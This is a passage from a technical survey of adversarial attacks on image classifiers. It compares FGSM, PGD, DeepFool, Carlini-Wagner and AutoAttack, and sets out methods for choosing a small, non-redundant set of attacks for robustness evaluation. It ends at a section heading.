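The two models at 0.00% had suffered what Wong and colleagues call catastrophic overfitting, in which a reasonably robust model loses all robustness to PGD within a couple of epochs (passes through the training data) but still resists FGSM. *Exploiting Frequency Spectrum of Adversarial Images for General Robustness* (2023) reports 97.1% accuracy under FGSM and 1.5% under PGD for one such network, a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. Testing with FGSM alone would have made this network look almost perfectly robust.

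Later work found the same collapse at different points in training. In *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* (2021), plain FGSM training collapsed at around epoch 30 and a modified version, FAST-FGSM, at around epoch 180. Both times, accuracy under PGD dropped suddenly while accuracy under FGSM rose sharply. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports a collapse at around epoch 13 and finds that training on a one-step variant of DeepFool can fail in the same way, so the problem is not limited to FGSM.

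Wong and colleagues suggest that this happens because FGSM from the original image changes each pixel value by exactly $+\epsilon$, $-\epsilon$ or 0, so the network learns to resist only those changes. When they ran PGD on an overfitted model, the successful changes tended to be between 0 and $\epsilon$ in size, which FGSM from the original image does not produce. A random start produces some of these intermediate values, which may be why it helped.

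An attack that leaves a model with 0.00% accuracy has broken every input, so it dominates every other attack on that model. Where PGD leaves one of these models with 1.5% accuracy, adding FGSM could lower the per-input figure by at most 1.5 points.

Training on FGSM doesn't always produce a model that only appears robust, though. For a small MNIST network trained with random-start FGSM, Wong and colleagues computed an exact robust accuracy of 96.8% at a budget of 0.1, compared with 97.53% under PGD. A weak attack can therefore be good enough for training even if it is useless for testing the resulting model.

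On ordinary models, careful iteration produces a stronger attack on average, but not on every model. Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD (three step sizes, each with and without momentum) on 43 models, using the same number of iterations for every attack. With the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD left an average robust accuracy of 54.00%, and the most often successful PGD version left 54.84%. Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 models but not on the other 11. These exceptions were mostly models with masked gradients, on which PGD did best with the extreme step size of $2\epsilon$. As in the one-pixel example, large steps can help where the gradient is a poor guide.

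### DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner

DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack both look for the smallest change that flips the label. DeepFool treats the model as linear around the current image. Let $z_k$ be the model's raw score, or logit, for class $k$, and $y$ the correct class. If the model really were linear, the l2 distance to the boundary with class $k$ would be

$$\frac{|z_k - z_y|}{\|\nabla z_k - \nabla z_y\|_2}.$$

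DeepFool uses a linear approximation of the model to find the nearest decision boundary, then steps straight towards it. Because the model is not actually linear, the step may fall short, so the attack recomputes the scores and gradients and steps again. It stops at the first image that the model mislabels and does not search for one closer to the original.

The Carlini-Wagner attack trades distance against misclassification throughout the search. For a target class $t$, its l2 version minimises

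$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} z_i - z_t,\; 0\right).$$

The second term is positive until the target class has the highest score, and zero afterwards. If the weight $c$ is too small, the search never leaves the correct class, and if it is too large, the search crosses the boundary but ends up further from the original input than necessary. The attack therefore repeats the minimisation, using binary search to find a small $c$ that still succeeds. For an untargeted result, it tries every wrong class and takes the closest success.

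Carlini and Wagner compared the two on undefended classifiers. Both succeeded on every image, but the mean l2 distances differed a lot.

| Dataset | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.11 | 1.36 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| ImageNet | 0.91 | 0.32 |

These are averages over images, so they don't establish dominance. Carlini-Wagner would be guaranteed to do at least as well as DeepFool on every image if it kept DeepFool's answer unless it found one closer to the original image, but it runs its own search from scratch.

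Carlini and Wagner say their attacks are never worse than earlier ones, but their results contain an exception even when attacks are compared by average distance. Under the l-infinity norm on CIFAR-10, with the easiest target class for each image, the older iterative gradient sign attack (BIM) had a mean distance of 0.0078, smaller than their attack's 0.0092. Their l-infinity attack uses a different algorithm from their l2 attack. Gradient descent works badly on the l-infinity norm because the norm penalises only the largest change, so the attack penalises every change above a threshold and lowers the threshold in stages.

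Finding the closer examples also takes more computation. Carlini and Wagner estimate that their l2 attack is 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones. In one set of experiments, they tried 20 values of $c$ with 10,000 steps each, or 200,000 steps per image and target class. DeepFool often finishes within 100 steps.

### How defensive distillation defeated the earlier attacks

On undefended networks, an evaluator could reasonably have seen DeepFool as a faster but somewhat less precise substitute for Carlini-Wagner. That judgement can be badly wrong for another model. Defensive distillation reduced the success rate of the earlier attacks to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's attacks still succeeded on every image.

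The defence changes the softmax, the last step of a classifier, which turns the logits into probabilities. A temperature $T$ controls how soft the probabilities are:

$$\mathrm{softmax}(z, T)_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

The defender trains a first network at a high temperature $T$, labels the training images with its probabilities, and trains a second network of the same shape on those labels at the same temperature. Because the logits are divided by $T$ during training, the second network learns to produce logits about $T$ times larger than normal. In use, it runs at temperature 1, so the logits are no longer scaled down. With $T = 100$, Carlini and Wagner found that the mean total size of the logits rose from 5.8 to 482.

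Logits this large make the probabilities extreme. A lead of 2 for the correct class over the runner-up becomes a lead of 200, and the runner-up's probability falls to about $10^{-87}$, which rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. The gradient of the probabilities rounds to zero too. Carlini and Wagner found that DeepFool and the older L-BFGS attack failed for this reason, even though adversarial examples still existed. Their own attack uses the logits, whose gradients don't vanish.

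Testing with a second attack did not reveal that defensive distillation was vulnerable. Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, reported that the defence held against FGSM as well as the Jacobian-based attack used in its original evaluation. FGSM uses the sign of the gradient, so it leaves the image unchanged where the gradient is zero. In the same month, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, modified a standard attack by shrinking the inputs to the softmax and making two other small changes, and succeeded on 96.4% of MNIST images. Breaking the defence apparently required a working gradient rather than a stronger kind of search.

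A CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues (2019) had the same fault. Croce and Hein found that the gradient of the cross-entropy loss was zero for almost every pixel value, and that dividing the logits by a constant made PGD effective again. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy only reduced the model's accuracy from 81.30% to 79.67%. The same attack reduced it to 44.50% when run with extra restarts and a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the logits. Croce and Hein add that the Carlini-Wagner loss does depend on the scale, so an extreme enough rescaling could in principle defeat it too.

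### Ranking attacks with AttackBench

AttackBench, which Cinà and colleagues built to compare attacks under equal conditions, is the broadest attempt to rank them. It covers 102 implementations on five CIFAR-10 models, and some of them also on four ImageNet models. Cinà and colleagues report 815 experiments in total, but the breakdown in their paper adds up to 650. Each attack gets at most 2,000 queries per image, counting forward and backward passes together. Once an attack reaches the limit, the software gives it correct predictions and zero gradients, so the search cannot progress, and keeps the closest adversarial example found by then.

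Each attack's optimality score follows from these distances in five steps.

1. For attack $a$ and each image $i$, record the smallest distance $d_{a,i}$ at which the attack succeeded. Images that the model already misclassifies get a distance of zero.
2. Plot the attack's robust accuracy $\rho_a(\epsilon)$, the share of images it has not broken at budget $\epsilon$, for every budget.
3. For each image, take the smallest distance that any attack found. These distances form the attack frontier, and they give a curve $\rho_*(\epsilon)$ of their own. Let $\epsilon_0$ be the budget at which this curve reaches zero.
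4. Measure the area under both curves from 0 to $\epsilon_0$. A smaller area means a stronger attack. With $\rho_0$ for the clean accuracy, the score on one model is

$$\xi_a = \frac{\rho_0\,\epsilon_0 - \int_0^{\epsilon_0} \rho_a(\epsilon)\,d\epsilon}{\rho_0\,\epsilon_0 - \int_0^{\epsilon_0} \rho_*(\epsilon)\,d\epsilon}.$$

5. Average the scores over the models.

An attack that finds nothing scores 0, and one that matches the frontier on every image scores 1, or 100%. The formula is easier to read as a sum over the images that the model classifies correctly:

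$$\xi_a = \frac{\sum_i \left(\epsilon_0 - \min(d_{a,i},\, \epsilon_0)\right)}{\sum_i \left(\epsilon_0 - d_{*,i}\right)},$$

where $d_{*,i}$ is the frontier distance. The score is thus an average over images, and two attacks with the same score can break different ones. Suppose that attack A finds distances of 1, 2, 4 and 4 on four images, and attack B finds 3, 2, 2 and 4. The frontier is 1, 2, 2 and 4, and both attacks score 5/7, or 71%. At a budget of 2, each breaks two images and together they break three.

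A score of exactly 100%, which no attack reached, would show that an attack dominated all the others on every image, at every budget and on every model tested. Below 100%, the score supports only the claim about averages. It also averages over budgets up to $\epsilon_0$, which the single hardest image determines, so an attack's rank may differ at the one budget an evaluator cares about.

On CIFAR-10 under the l-infinity norm, the targeted version of Auto-PGD came first with 97.6%. FGSM scored 62.9%, Carlini-Wagner 62.5%, and the DeepFool implementation in the Foolbox library 46.8%. The test conditions partly explain why FGSM did as well as Carlini-Wagner and better than DeepFool. Cinà and colleagues ran every attack untargeted and with its default settings, apart from changes to fit the query limit. That limit affected Carlini-Wagner most, because its search for $c$ and all its steps had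 to fit into 2,000 queries, enough for about 1,000 steps. FGSM scored higher because AttackBench runs fixed-budget attacks at many step sizes, which took about 40 forward and 20 backward passes per image, so its score is not that of one full-size step.

The averages also hide large differences between models. The table gives the scores, in per cent, on each of the five models, using the AdvLib version of Carlini-Wagner.

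| Model | Auto-PGD, targeted | FGSM | Carlini-Wagner | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 99.5 | 56.2 | 61.0 | 67.0 |
| Zhang and colleagues (2020), certified defence | 97.6 | 84.1 | 77.0 | 79.5 |
| Stutz and colleagues (2019), adversarial training | 96.2 | 62.1 | 0.6 | 27.0 |
| Xiao and colleagues (2020), masked gradients | 94.7 | 51.8 | 81.4 | 0.9 |
| Wang and colleagues (2023), adversarial training | 99.8 | 60.3 | 94.9 | 59.7 |

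Of the three attacks other than Auto-PGD, FGSM did best on two models, Carlini-Wagner on two and DeepFool on one. The ranking was more consistent under the l2 norm, which both DeepFool and the main Carlini-Wagner attack were designed for. Foolbox's Carlini-Wagner outscored Foolbox's DeepFool on all five models even with the reduced search, although its lead on the certified defence was only 58.3% to 57.6%.

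The implementation can matter more than the choice of attack. On ImageNet under l2, Auto-PGD scored 95.9% in AdvLib's version and 36.2% in the original code, a wider gap than the one between Auto-PGD and FGSM above. Cinà and colleagues note that the original code used the cross-entropy loss by default, while AdvLib used the scale-independent loss of Croce and Hein. On the certified CIFAR-10 model under l-infinity, FGSM scored 84.1% and Auto-PGD scored 62.0% in another library, ART, although a ranking that ignored implementation would have placed Auto-PGD above FGSM.

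Some of the published scores are also hard to reconcile with the definition. On the undefended model, one library's Auto-PGD stopped after a single forward pass and never computed a gradient. It succeeded on 5.2% of the images, presumably those that the model already misclassified. The formula gives it a score of 0, but the paper lists 66.0%, which is higher than FGSM's score. Scores for implementations that fail on many images may therefore be unreliable. One of these is the ART version of Carlini-Wagner, which produced the 62.5% above and succeeded on 86.2% of images on average. The AdvLib version in the table succeeded on at least 95.9% of the images for every model, and its scores average 63.0%, so using it instead gives about the same comparison with FGSM.

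### A model that reverses the ranking

Xiao and colleagues' defence is a counterexample to any ranking of attacks meant to hold for every model. Their network keeps only the largest activations in a layer and sets the rest to zero, so its output can jump when the input changes slightly. Croce and Hein ran their four attacks on a CIFAR-10 network of this kind at an l-infinity budget of 0.031. The table compares the results with those for a model by Mustafa and colleagues (2019) at 8/255.

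| Attack | Xiao and colleagues | Mustafa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 79.28% | 89.16% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 39.99% | 8.16% |
| Auto-PGD, targeted | 32.34% | 1.13% |
| FAB, targeted | 79.28% | 0.71% |
| Square Attack | 20.44% | 33.91% |
| All four, per input | 18.50% | 0.28% |

FAB was the strongest single attack on Mustafa and colleagues' model but broke no images on Xiao and colleagues'. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, was the weakest on Mustafa and colleagues' model but the strongest on Xiao and colleagues'. On the latter, the other three attacks together leave at most 32.34% accuracy, and adding Square Attack lowers this to 18.50%. An evaluator who had dropped Square Attack after seeing the results on Mustafa and colleagues' model could have overestimated the robustness of Xiao and colleagues' by up to 13.84 percentage points. The error would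 be smaller if the two Auto-PGD attacks broke different images. Square Attack still missed 194 images that the Auto-PGD attacks broke on this model, so it could not replace them.

AttackBench's results for the same defence suggest why FAB did badly. DeepFool and FAB both approximate the class boundary by a flat surface. Under l-infinity, DeepFool scored 0.9% and the original FAB 0.8%, while FGSM scored 51.8%. When the model's output changes abruptly, an approximation that relies on precise local gradients seems to work worse than a crude step.

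Croce and Hein also calculated, for each of their four attacks, the largest gap between that attack and the best of the four on any of the models without randomness.

| Attack | Largest shortfall | Model on which it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, targeted | Under 12 points | Xiao and colleagues (2020) |
| FAB, targeted | 59 points | Xiao and colleagues (2020) |
| Square Attack | 70 points | Chan and colleagues (2020) |
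| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 89 points | Pang and colleagues (2020) |

By this measure, targeted Auto-PGD is by far the safest choice for anyone who can run only one of these attacks. The shortfalls are minimums, because each attack is compared with only three others and a model outside the survey might produce a larger shortfall. On Xiao and colleagues' network, the shortfall of under 12 points is 1,190 of the 10,000 test images.

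## Redundant attacks and how to choose a small set

Targeted Auto-PGD may be the safest choice for an evaluator who can run only one attack, but most can run several. The best second attack is the one that breaks the most inputs the first one missed, which isn't always the second-strongest. An attack is redundant, even if it is strong on its own, when the other attacks in the set already break all or nearly all of the inputs it breaks.

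### Marginal contribution

Let $B_a$ be the set of inputs that the model classifies correctly before any attack and that attack $a$ breaks. The marginal contribution of $a$ to a set of attacks $A$ is the share of the $n$ test inputs that $a$ breaks and no other member does:

$$\mathrm{MC}(a, A) = \frac{1}{n}\left|\, B_a \setminus \bigcup_{b \in A,\; b \neq a} B_b \,\right|.$$

This is exactly how much the per-input worst-case accuracy would rise if the evaluator removed $a$.

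In the ten-input example above, attack A breaks inputs 1 to 6, B breaks 1 to 4, and C breaks 5 to 8. A is the strongest, but its marginal contribution is zero because B and C together break everything it breaks. C is weaker but contributes 20 points. B's contribution is also zero, yet removing both A and B would raise the measured accuracy from 20% to 60%. An evaluator shortening a list should therefore remove one redundant attack at a time and recalculate the contributions after each removal.

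Strong but redundant attacks are common in practice. Croce and Hein ran their four attacks on six models trained to resist l2 changes. On all six, targeted Auto-PGD alone gave the same robust accuracy as the four attacks together. The other three added nothing, even though one of them, FAB, came within 0.3 points of the combined result on every model.

The clearest evidence that weak attacks can contribute more than strong ones comes from the neighbouring field of membership inference, where attacks try to tell whether a given record was in a model's training data. In *Ensembling Membership Inference Attacks Against Tabular Generative Models*, Ward, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested eight such attacks on synthetic data from nine kinds of generator and 57 datasets. They removed each attack in turn from a combined attack and measured the change. Judged by the share of training records detected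 at a 10% false-positive rate, the attack that did best on its own contributed least to the combination, and the one that did worst contributed most. They combined the attacks by averaging or voting, so adding an attack could also make the result worse, which cannot happen under per-input worst-case scoring. Individual strength can therefore be a poor guide to contribution, but the study doesn't show how often this happens with image classifiers.

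### BIM and PGD

BIM and PGD are the standard example of redundant attacks. Carlini and colleagues call them nearly identical apart from PGD's random first step, and advise running only one of them, along with a different kind of attack.

Running both BIM and PGD is in effect running one attack from two starting points. On Wong and colleagues' ImageNet classifier, nine extra random starts lowered the accuracy under PGD by only 0.03 points, so adding a BIM run would probably have made about as little difference. Neither attack is guaranteed to do at least as well as the other, though. If a defence makes the gradient vanish at the original image, BIM cannot move, while PGD may start somewhere with a usable gradient.

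In *Composite Adversarial Attacks*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2020) searched automatically for good combinations of attacks. They also found redundancy, as adding PGD to MI, a version of PGD with momentum, brought little improvement. They attribute this to the two attacks' shared principle and objective. Attacks based on cross-entropy gained more from being combined with one that uses the Carlini-Wagner loss.

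An evaluator who looks only at marginal contributions may remove both of two near-duplicate attacks when only one should be removed. If a set contains both BIM and PGD, each will contribute almost nothing because the other breaks the same inputs. Removing both would lose those inputs if no other attack in the set breaks them.

### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Croce and Hein named their set of four attacks AutoAttack. It became the usual test for image classifiers, and RobustBench uses it for its leaderboard. The attacks differ in objective, search method and use of gradients.

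| Attack | Objective | Search | Gradients | Work per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Raise the cross-entropy loss | Steps within the budget | Yes | 1 run of 100 steps |
| Auto-PGD, targeted | Raise the DLR loss for a chosen wrong class | Steps within the budget | Yes | 9 runs of 100 steps |
| FAB, targeted | Find the smallest change that reaches the boundary with a chosen wrong class | Steps towards a flat approximation of the boundary | Yes | 9 runs of 100 steps |
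| Square Attack | Worsen the model's scores | Random square-shaped changes | No | 1 run of 5,000 queries |

The two versions of Auto-PGD share a search method, so they might look like near-duplicates, but their losses make them quite different. The difference of logits ratio (DLR) is the scale-independent loss mentioned above. In its untargeted form it is

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x, y) = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

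where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest logits. The numerator is the correct class's lead over its closest rival. If the three highest logits are 5, 3 and 1 and the correct class has the 5, the loss is $-2/4 = -0.5$. Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves it at $-0.5$, whereas the same change can make the gradient of the cross-entropy loss vanish.

Croce and Hein ran untargeted Auto-PGD with three losses on 43 models. Average robust accuracy was 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the Carlini-Wagner loss and 48.53% with DLR. Replacing the best fixed-step PGD with Auto-PGD had lowered the cross-entropy figure by less than one point, so on these models the loss mattered much more than the step rule. The main reason to prefer DLR to the Carlini-Wagner loss was to avoid bad failures, since the Carlini-Wagner loss did up to 21 points worse than DLR on individual models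 and never more than 5 points better.

Croce and Hein give two reasons for including diverse attacks. First, certain attacks fail badly on some models, but in their tests at least one of their four attacks always worked well. This matters when the evaluator doesn't yet know what kind of model will be tested. Second, even when every attack works, diverse attacks can reach similar accuracy on the same model while breaking different images, so combining them lowers the measured accuracy.

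The benefit of combining the four attacks depends heavily on the model. On a model by Carmon and colleagues (2019), targeted Auto-PGD alone left 59.54% accuracy, and all four attacks together left 59.53%. FAB broke 2,957 of the 10,000 test images and the other two attacks broke more than 2,300 each, but together these three broke only one image that targeted Auto-PGD had not. On Wang and Zhang's model, the best single attack left 29.10% accuracy, and all four together left 26.93%.

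Carmon and colleagues' model is the more typical of the two. Croce and Hein tested 28 CIFAR-10 models under l-infinity limits. On 14 of them, the full set of attacks broke at most three more images than the best single attack, and on five it broke over 100 more. On all five, the cross-entropy version of Auto-PGD did much worse than the targeted version. But a wide gap between these versions doesn't guarantee a large gain from the full set. On one model by Pang and colleagues (2020), the gap was over 13 points, but the full set broke only two more images than the best single attack.

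An evaluator who saw only the result for Carmon and colleagues' model might keep targeted Auto-PGD and drop the other attacks. The accuracy they measured on Wang and Zhang's model would then be 2.8 points too high.

### Choosing attacks as a coverage problem

Croce and Hein chose the members of AutoAttack by judgement. An evaluator who has recorded which inputs each attack in a large pool breaks can instead calculate which small set breaks the most. Under per-input worst-case scoring, this is a coverage problem. Each attack covers the inputs it breaks, and the aim is to choose $k$ attacks that cover as many as possible. Let

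$$F(A) = \frac{1}{n}\left|\bigcup_{a \in A} B_a\right|$$

be the share of inputs that the set $A$ breaks.

Adding an attack never lowers $F$, but its gain can only shrink as the set grows. If the set $A'$ contains $A$, any input that the new attack adds to $A'$ is one that $A'$ missed, so $A$ missed it too. The gain from adding the attack to $A$ is therefore at least as large:

$$F(A \cup \{a\}) - F(A) \;\ge\; F(A' \cup \{a\}) - F(A').$$

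Once the attacks have run, a computer can compare every possible set from a small pool. There are 210 ways to choose four attacks from ten, and about 4.2 million ways to choose four from AttackBench's 102 implementations. Choosing ten from 102 gives about 21 trillion sets, which is too many to compare one by one.

Greedy selection is the usual method. It starts with the attack that breaks the most inputs, then repeatedly adds the attack that breaks the most of those remaining. The result isn't always the best set. Suppose attack X breaks inputs 3 to 7 of eight, Y breaks 1 to 4, and Z breaks 5 to 8. Greedy selection takes X first because it breaks five inputs, then adds Y, which brings the total to seven. Y and Z together would have broken all eight. If the evaluator then adds Z, X becomes redundant, so marginal contributions are worth rechecking once the selection is complete.

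When every attack costs the same, there is a limit to how badly the greedy method can do. Let $F^*$ be the share of inputs that the best set of $k$ attacks breaks, and $F_j$ the share that the greedy set breaks after $j$ choices. The best set must break at least $F^* - F_j$ of the inputs that the greedy set has missed. It has only $k$ members, so at least one of them breaks a $k$-th of that amount, and the next greedy choice does at least as well. Each choice therefore reduces the gap to at most $1 - 1/k$ of its previous size, and after $k$ choices

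$$F_k \;\ge\; \left(1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{k}\right)^k\right) F^* \;>\; \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{e}\right) F^* \;\approx\; 0.63\, F^*.$$

Four attacks chosen greedily are guaranteed to break at least 68% as many inputs as the best four would, which is a weak guarantee. If the best four would break 60% of the inputs, the greedy four might break only 41%, and the reported robust accuracy would be 59% instead of 40%. But greedy selection always includes the strongest single attack, so it never does worse than that attack alone.

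The guarantee also covers only the model and inputs the evaluator used to select the attacks. In a small sample, an attack with a small marginal contribution can appear redundant. With 300 images, an attack whose true marginal contribution is 1% has about a 95% chance of breaking at least one image that the others miss, but at 0.1% the chance is only 26%.

### Automated selection

Attacks differ in how much computation they need, and most can run for more or fewer steps. Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, adapted greedy selection to this with a method called AutoAE. Its candidates are pairs of an attack and a number of steps. At each stage, it adds the pair with the largest gain in success rate per step. It stops when no pair would raise the success rate or when the best pair would push the total number of steps over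 the limit.

Liu and colleagues prove that the resulting set breaks at least $1 - 1/e$ of what any set could break with the same number of steps. They also show that finding the best set is NP-hard in general, so no known fast method always finds it. As in the simple case, the proof applies to one defence at a time.

Liu and colleagues built one set for l-infinity and one for l2, using 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images, one adversarially trained model for each norm and at most 1,000 steps in total. The method selected seven runs for l-infinity and five for l2. They then removed any run if the set also contained a longer run of the same attack, which left four attacks for l-infinity and three for l2. They say that this cannot weaken the set, but that is doubtful for Auto-PGD because its step sizes depend on the total number of steps. A short run is therefore not the same as the first part of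 a long one, and it may break an image that the longer run does not.

Without further tuning, the two sets did at least as well as AutoAttack and Mao and colleagues' method on 44 of 45 leading defences. For 29, they gave the lowest robust accuracy yet found. But the margins were tiny. On the ten highest-ranked CIFAR-10 defences under l-infinity, AutoAE's robust accuracy was 0.01 to 0.09 percentage points below AutoAttack's, or one to nine images in 10,000. AutoAE's main benefit is that it needed far fewer steps and no expert to choose the attacks.

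In Composite Adversarial Attacks, Mao and colleagues run attacks in sequence, each starting from the image that the previous one produced. Where there is a norm limit, the method clips or rescales the accumulated change to stay within it. A genetic algorithm picks the sequence by repeatedly recombining and altering the best candidates, using a score that rewards success and penalises extra steps. The pool of attacks had 32 entries, including one that does nothing, which allows for shorter sequences.

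For l-infinity, the search chose two runs of a multi-targeted attack followed by one with the Carlini-Wagner loss, and left out FGSM. The table shows the results on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model.

| Method | Gradient computations | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best single attack in the pool | 900 | 50.12% |
| Best set of separate attacks | 800 | 49.58% |
| AutoAttack | 4,850 | 49.25% |
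| Sequence of attacks | 800 | 49.18% |

In a sequence, the inputs an attack breaks depend on the attacks before it, so marginal contributions no longer have to shrink. In one of Mao and colleagues' examples, running FGSM after an attack that moves or rotates the image gave a 26% higher error rate than running the two separately and keeping the better result. The effect was even larger on two defences for telling birds from bicycles, a task with no norm limit. Their accuracy fell from close to 100% against each attack in the pool to close to 0% against the best sequence. Part of that drop may come from the size of the changes, since a sequence with no overall limit can alter an image more than any of its members. Still, an attack that looks redundant in a set of separate attacks may be useful as a first step for another.

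*Composite Adversarial Attacks* and AutoAE both let an evaluator choose attacks using one model and reuse them on others. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) describes a method that runs a new search for each defence. The search covers sequences of attacks, loss functions, ways of modifying the network before attacking it, and many settings. On ten models, it found between 3% and 50% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack. The paper reports that the improvement from Mao and colleagues' method was at most 1% on defences based on adversarial training. Part of the larger gain probably comes from the wider choice of attacks rather than better selection.

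### Choosing attacks under a query budget

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Frontiers* that AutoAE selects attacks for a single perturbation budget, and that another extension of AutoAttack, Adaptive-AA, tunes the attacks' settings. Neither shows how close a chosen set comes to the best result available from a larger pool. The method in *Adversarial Frontiers* compares each set with the attack frontier of the whole pool. It uses minimum-norm attacks, so one evaluation covers every perturbation budget.

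The pool contains seven attacks, not all of which work under every norm. One is a new minimum-norm version of Auto-PGD. Each attack has an ordinary run and nine runs aimed at different wrong classes, and most also have five random restarts. Every run lasts 500 steps, or 1,000 queries. The researchers record the best distance every ten queries so they can calculate what a shorter run would have achieved.

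A set is a list of query allocations $q$, one for each run. Its score $\bar{\xi}(q)$ is AttackBench's optimality score, applied to the best distance that the whole set found for each image and averaged over the models. The greedy algorithm starts with no queries and considers every permitted increase, in steps of 100. If an increase takes run $a$ from $q_a$ to $\hat{q}$ queries and changes the list to $q'$, its gain per added query is

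$$g = \frac{\bar{\xi}(q') - \bar{\xi}(q)}{\hat{q} - q_a}.$$

The algorithm repeatedly makes the increase with the largest $g$ until it has used up the budget or no increase raises the score. It therefore makes an increase of 200 queries that raises the score by 0.4 points before one of 1,000 queries that raises it by 1 point.

Scionis and colleagues call this a heuristic and state no guarantee. Gains still shrink as the set improves, because only the smallest distance found for each image counts. But a restart can receive queries only if the ordinary run of the same attack also receives some, and the simple case above does not cover rules like this.

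They selected the attacks using 17 defended models and tested the selection on 13 others, with 1,000 images for each model and norm. The budgets were 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image, and each larger set of attacks extends the smaller one.

| Attack under l1 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 12,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy: ordinary run | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy: restarts | 900 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
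| Auto-PGD, DLR: ordinary run | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Auto-PGD, DLR: restarts | 0 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| PDPGD: ordinary run | 400 | 600 | 600 |
| PDPGD: restarts | 400 | 1,100 | 2,100 |
| FMN: ordinary run | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| FMN: restarts | 200 | 200 | 200 |

FMN (fast minimum-norm) shrinks its search radius after each success and widens it after a failure. Its ordinary run receives only 100 queries, or 50 steps, and its restarts receive 200 more. The selection algorithm included these 300 queries in the smallest set, but gave FMN none of the next 8,000. A very short run can therefore be worth including even when a longer one is not. The algorithm never removes queries it has already allocated, though, so FMN's place in the largest set doesn't prove that it still adds anything there. Removing FMN and recalculating the score would show whether it does.

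The next table shows how many of the 13 held-out models each set matched or beat AutoAttack on. It compares them first by optimality score, which covers all perturbation budgets, and then by robust accuracy at the single budget evaluators usually use for AutoAttack.

| Norm | All budgets: 4,000 queries | 8,000 | 12,000 | Usual budget: 4,000 queries | 8,000 | 12,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
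| l1 | 8 | 12 | 13 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| l2 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| l-infinity | 9 | 10 | 10 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The results are strongest under l2, where the largest set lowered robust accuracy at the usual budget by 1.5 points more than AutoAttack on average. Under l-infinity, the most studied norm, AutoAttack was ahead by 0.2 points. The optimality score favours the selected sets, because the algorithm chose them using that score, while accuracy at a single budget favours AutoAttack, which was designed for one budget at a time. To score AutoAttack, Scionis and colleagues had to run it at ten budgets and interpolate linearly between the results.

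AutoAttack and the new sets also differ in how many queries they need. On the held-out models, AutoAttack needed between about 200 and 7,000 queries per image at its usual budget, with the highest figures on the most robust models. Under l1 it never needed more than 3,682, yet the 4,000-query set matched its accuracy on only two models. An evaluator who needs a single l1 figure may therefore do better with AutoAttack, but getting the whole curve would mean running AutoAttack many times, and the new sets then need far fewer queries.

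The average optimality score on the held-out models was within 0.4 points of the score on the training models, so the selection generalised well. But nine of the 13 held-out models come from the same paper or software library as one of the training models. The test shows that the sets work on new models of familiar kinds, but it is weaker evidence that they work on unfamiliar defences.

Small sets are also useful for rejecting weak defences early. Scionis and colleagues conclude that an evaluator can stop testing a new model if its accuracy after 4,000 queries is already below an established model's accuracy after 12,000 at every perturbation budget, since further queries can only lower the new model's curve. That is reasonable for a leaderboard, but it doesn't prove that the new model is less robust, because the established model's curve is also an upper bound that a better attack might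 lower.

The same caution applies to the optimality scores. On the held-out models, the largest l1 set averaged 98.9%, so it came close to the best result of this particular pool. It used about a sixth of the roughly 70,000 queries per image that the whole pool would take under l1. The score doesn't measure how far the pool itself is from the true minimum distances, and adding one good attack to the pool could lower every set's score. Scionis and colleagues also had to run the whole pool on the training models before selecting any attacks, and the query budgets don't include those runs.

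Every attack in the pool is white-box and uses gradients, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the pool cannot fairly test defences that mask gradients. Square Attack was the strongest of the four attacks on Xiao and colleagues' network. On a model like that, a set chosen only from gradient-based attacks could score close to 100% and still miss more than a thousand images that Square Attack breaks.

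## The argument that a longer list of attacks is more complete

Any small set of attacks may leave out the one that a new model would fail against. An evaluator could avoid that risk by not choosing at all and running every attack available. Researchers seldom write out the case for doing so, but a fair reconstruction has three premises:

1. A robustness claim says that no permitted attack succeeds.
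2. Each further attack that the model survives supports the claim.
3. An added attack can only lower the measured robust accuracy, so it cannot mislead.

Therefore, an evaluation should include every available attack.

Carlini and colleagues state the first premise of this completeness argument almost in these words, calling robustness a "negative goal" that requires showing that no attack gets through. They also hold a narrower version of the second premise. They think people can come to trust a defence only by trying hard and failing to break it with adaptive attacks, which are designed against that particular defence, and that tests with other attacks are of very limited use. Croce and Hein rely on something like the third premise when they count an image as broken if any of their four attacks breaks it.

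The conclusion also has some support. Carlini and colleagues ask authors to make sure they have considered all known attack approaches, though not necessarily run them, because existing attacks have defeated many defences without any modification. *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness* (2021) observes that most defences come with incomplete or incorrect evaluations, and concludes that rigorous and comprehensive ones are needed. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), which used 15 attacks, lists its "complete threat models" among its advantages over DeepSec. The reconstruction adds the step from remarks like these to "run everything".

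### How much a failed attack tells the evaluator

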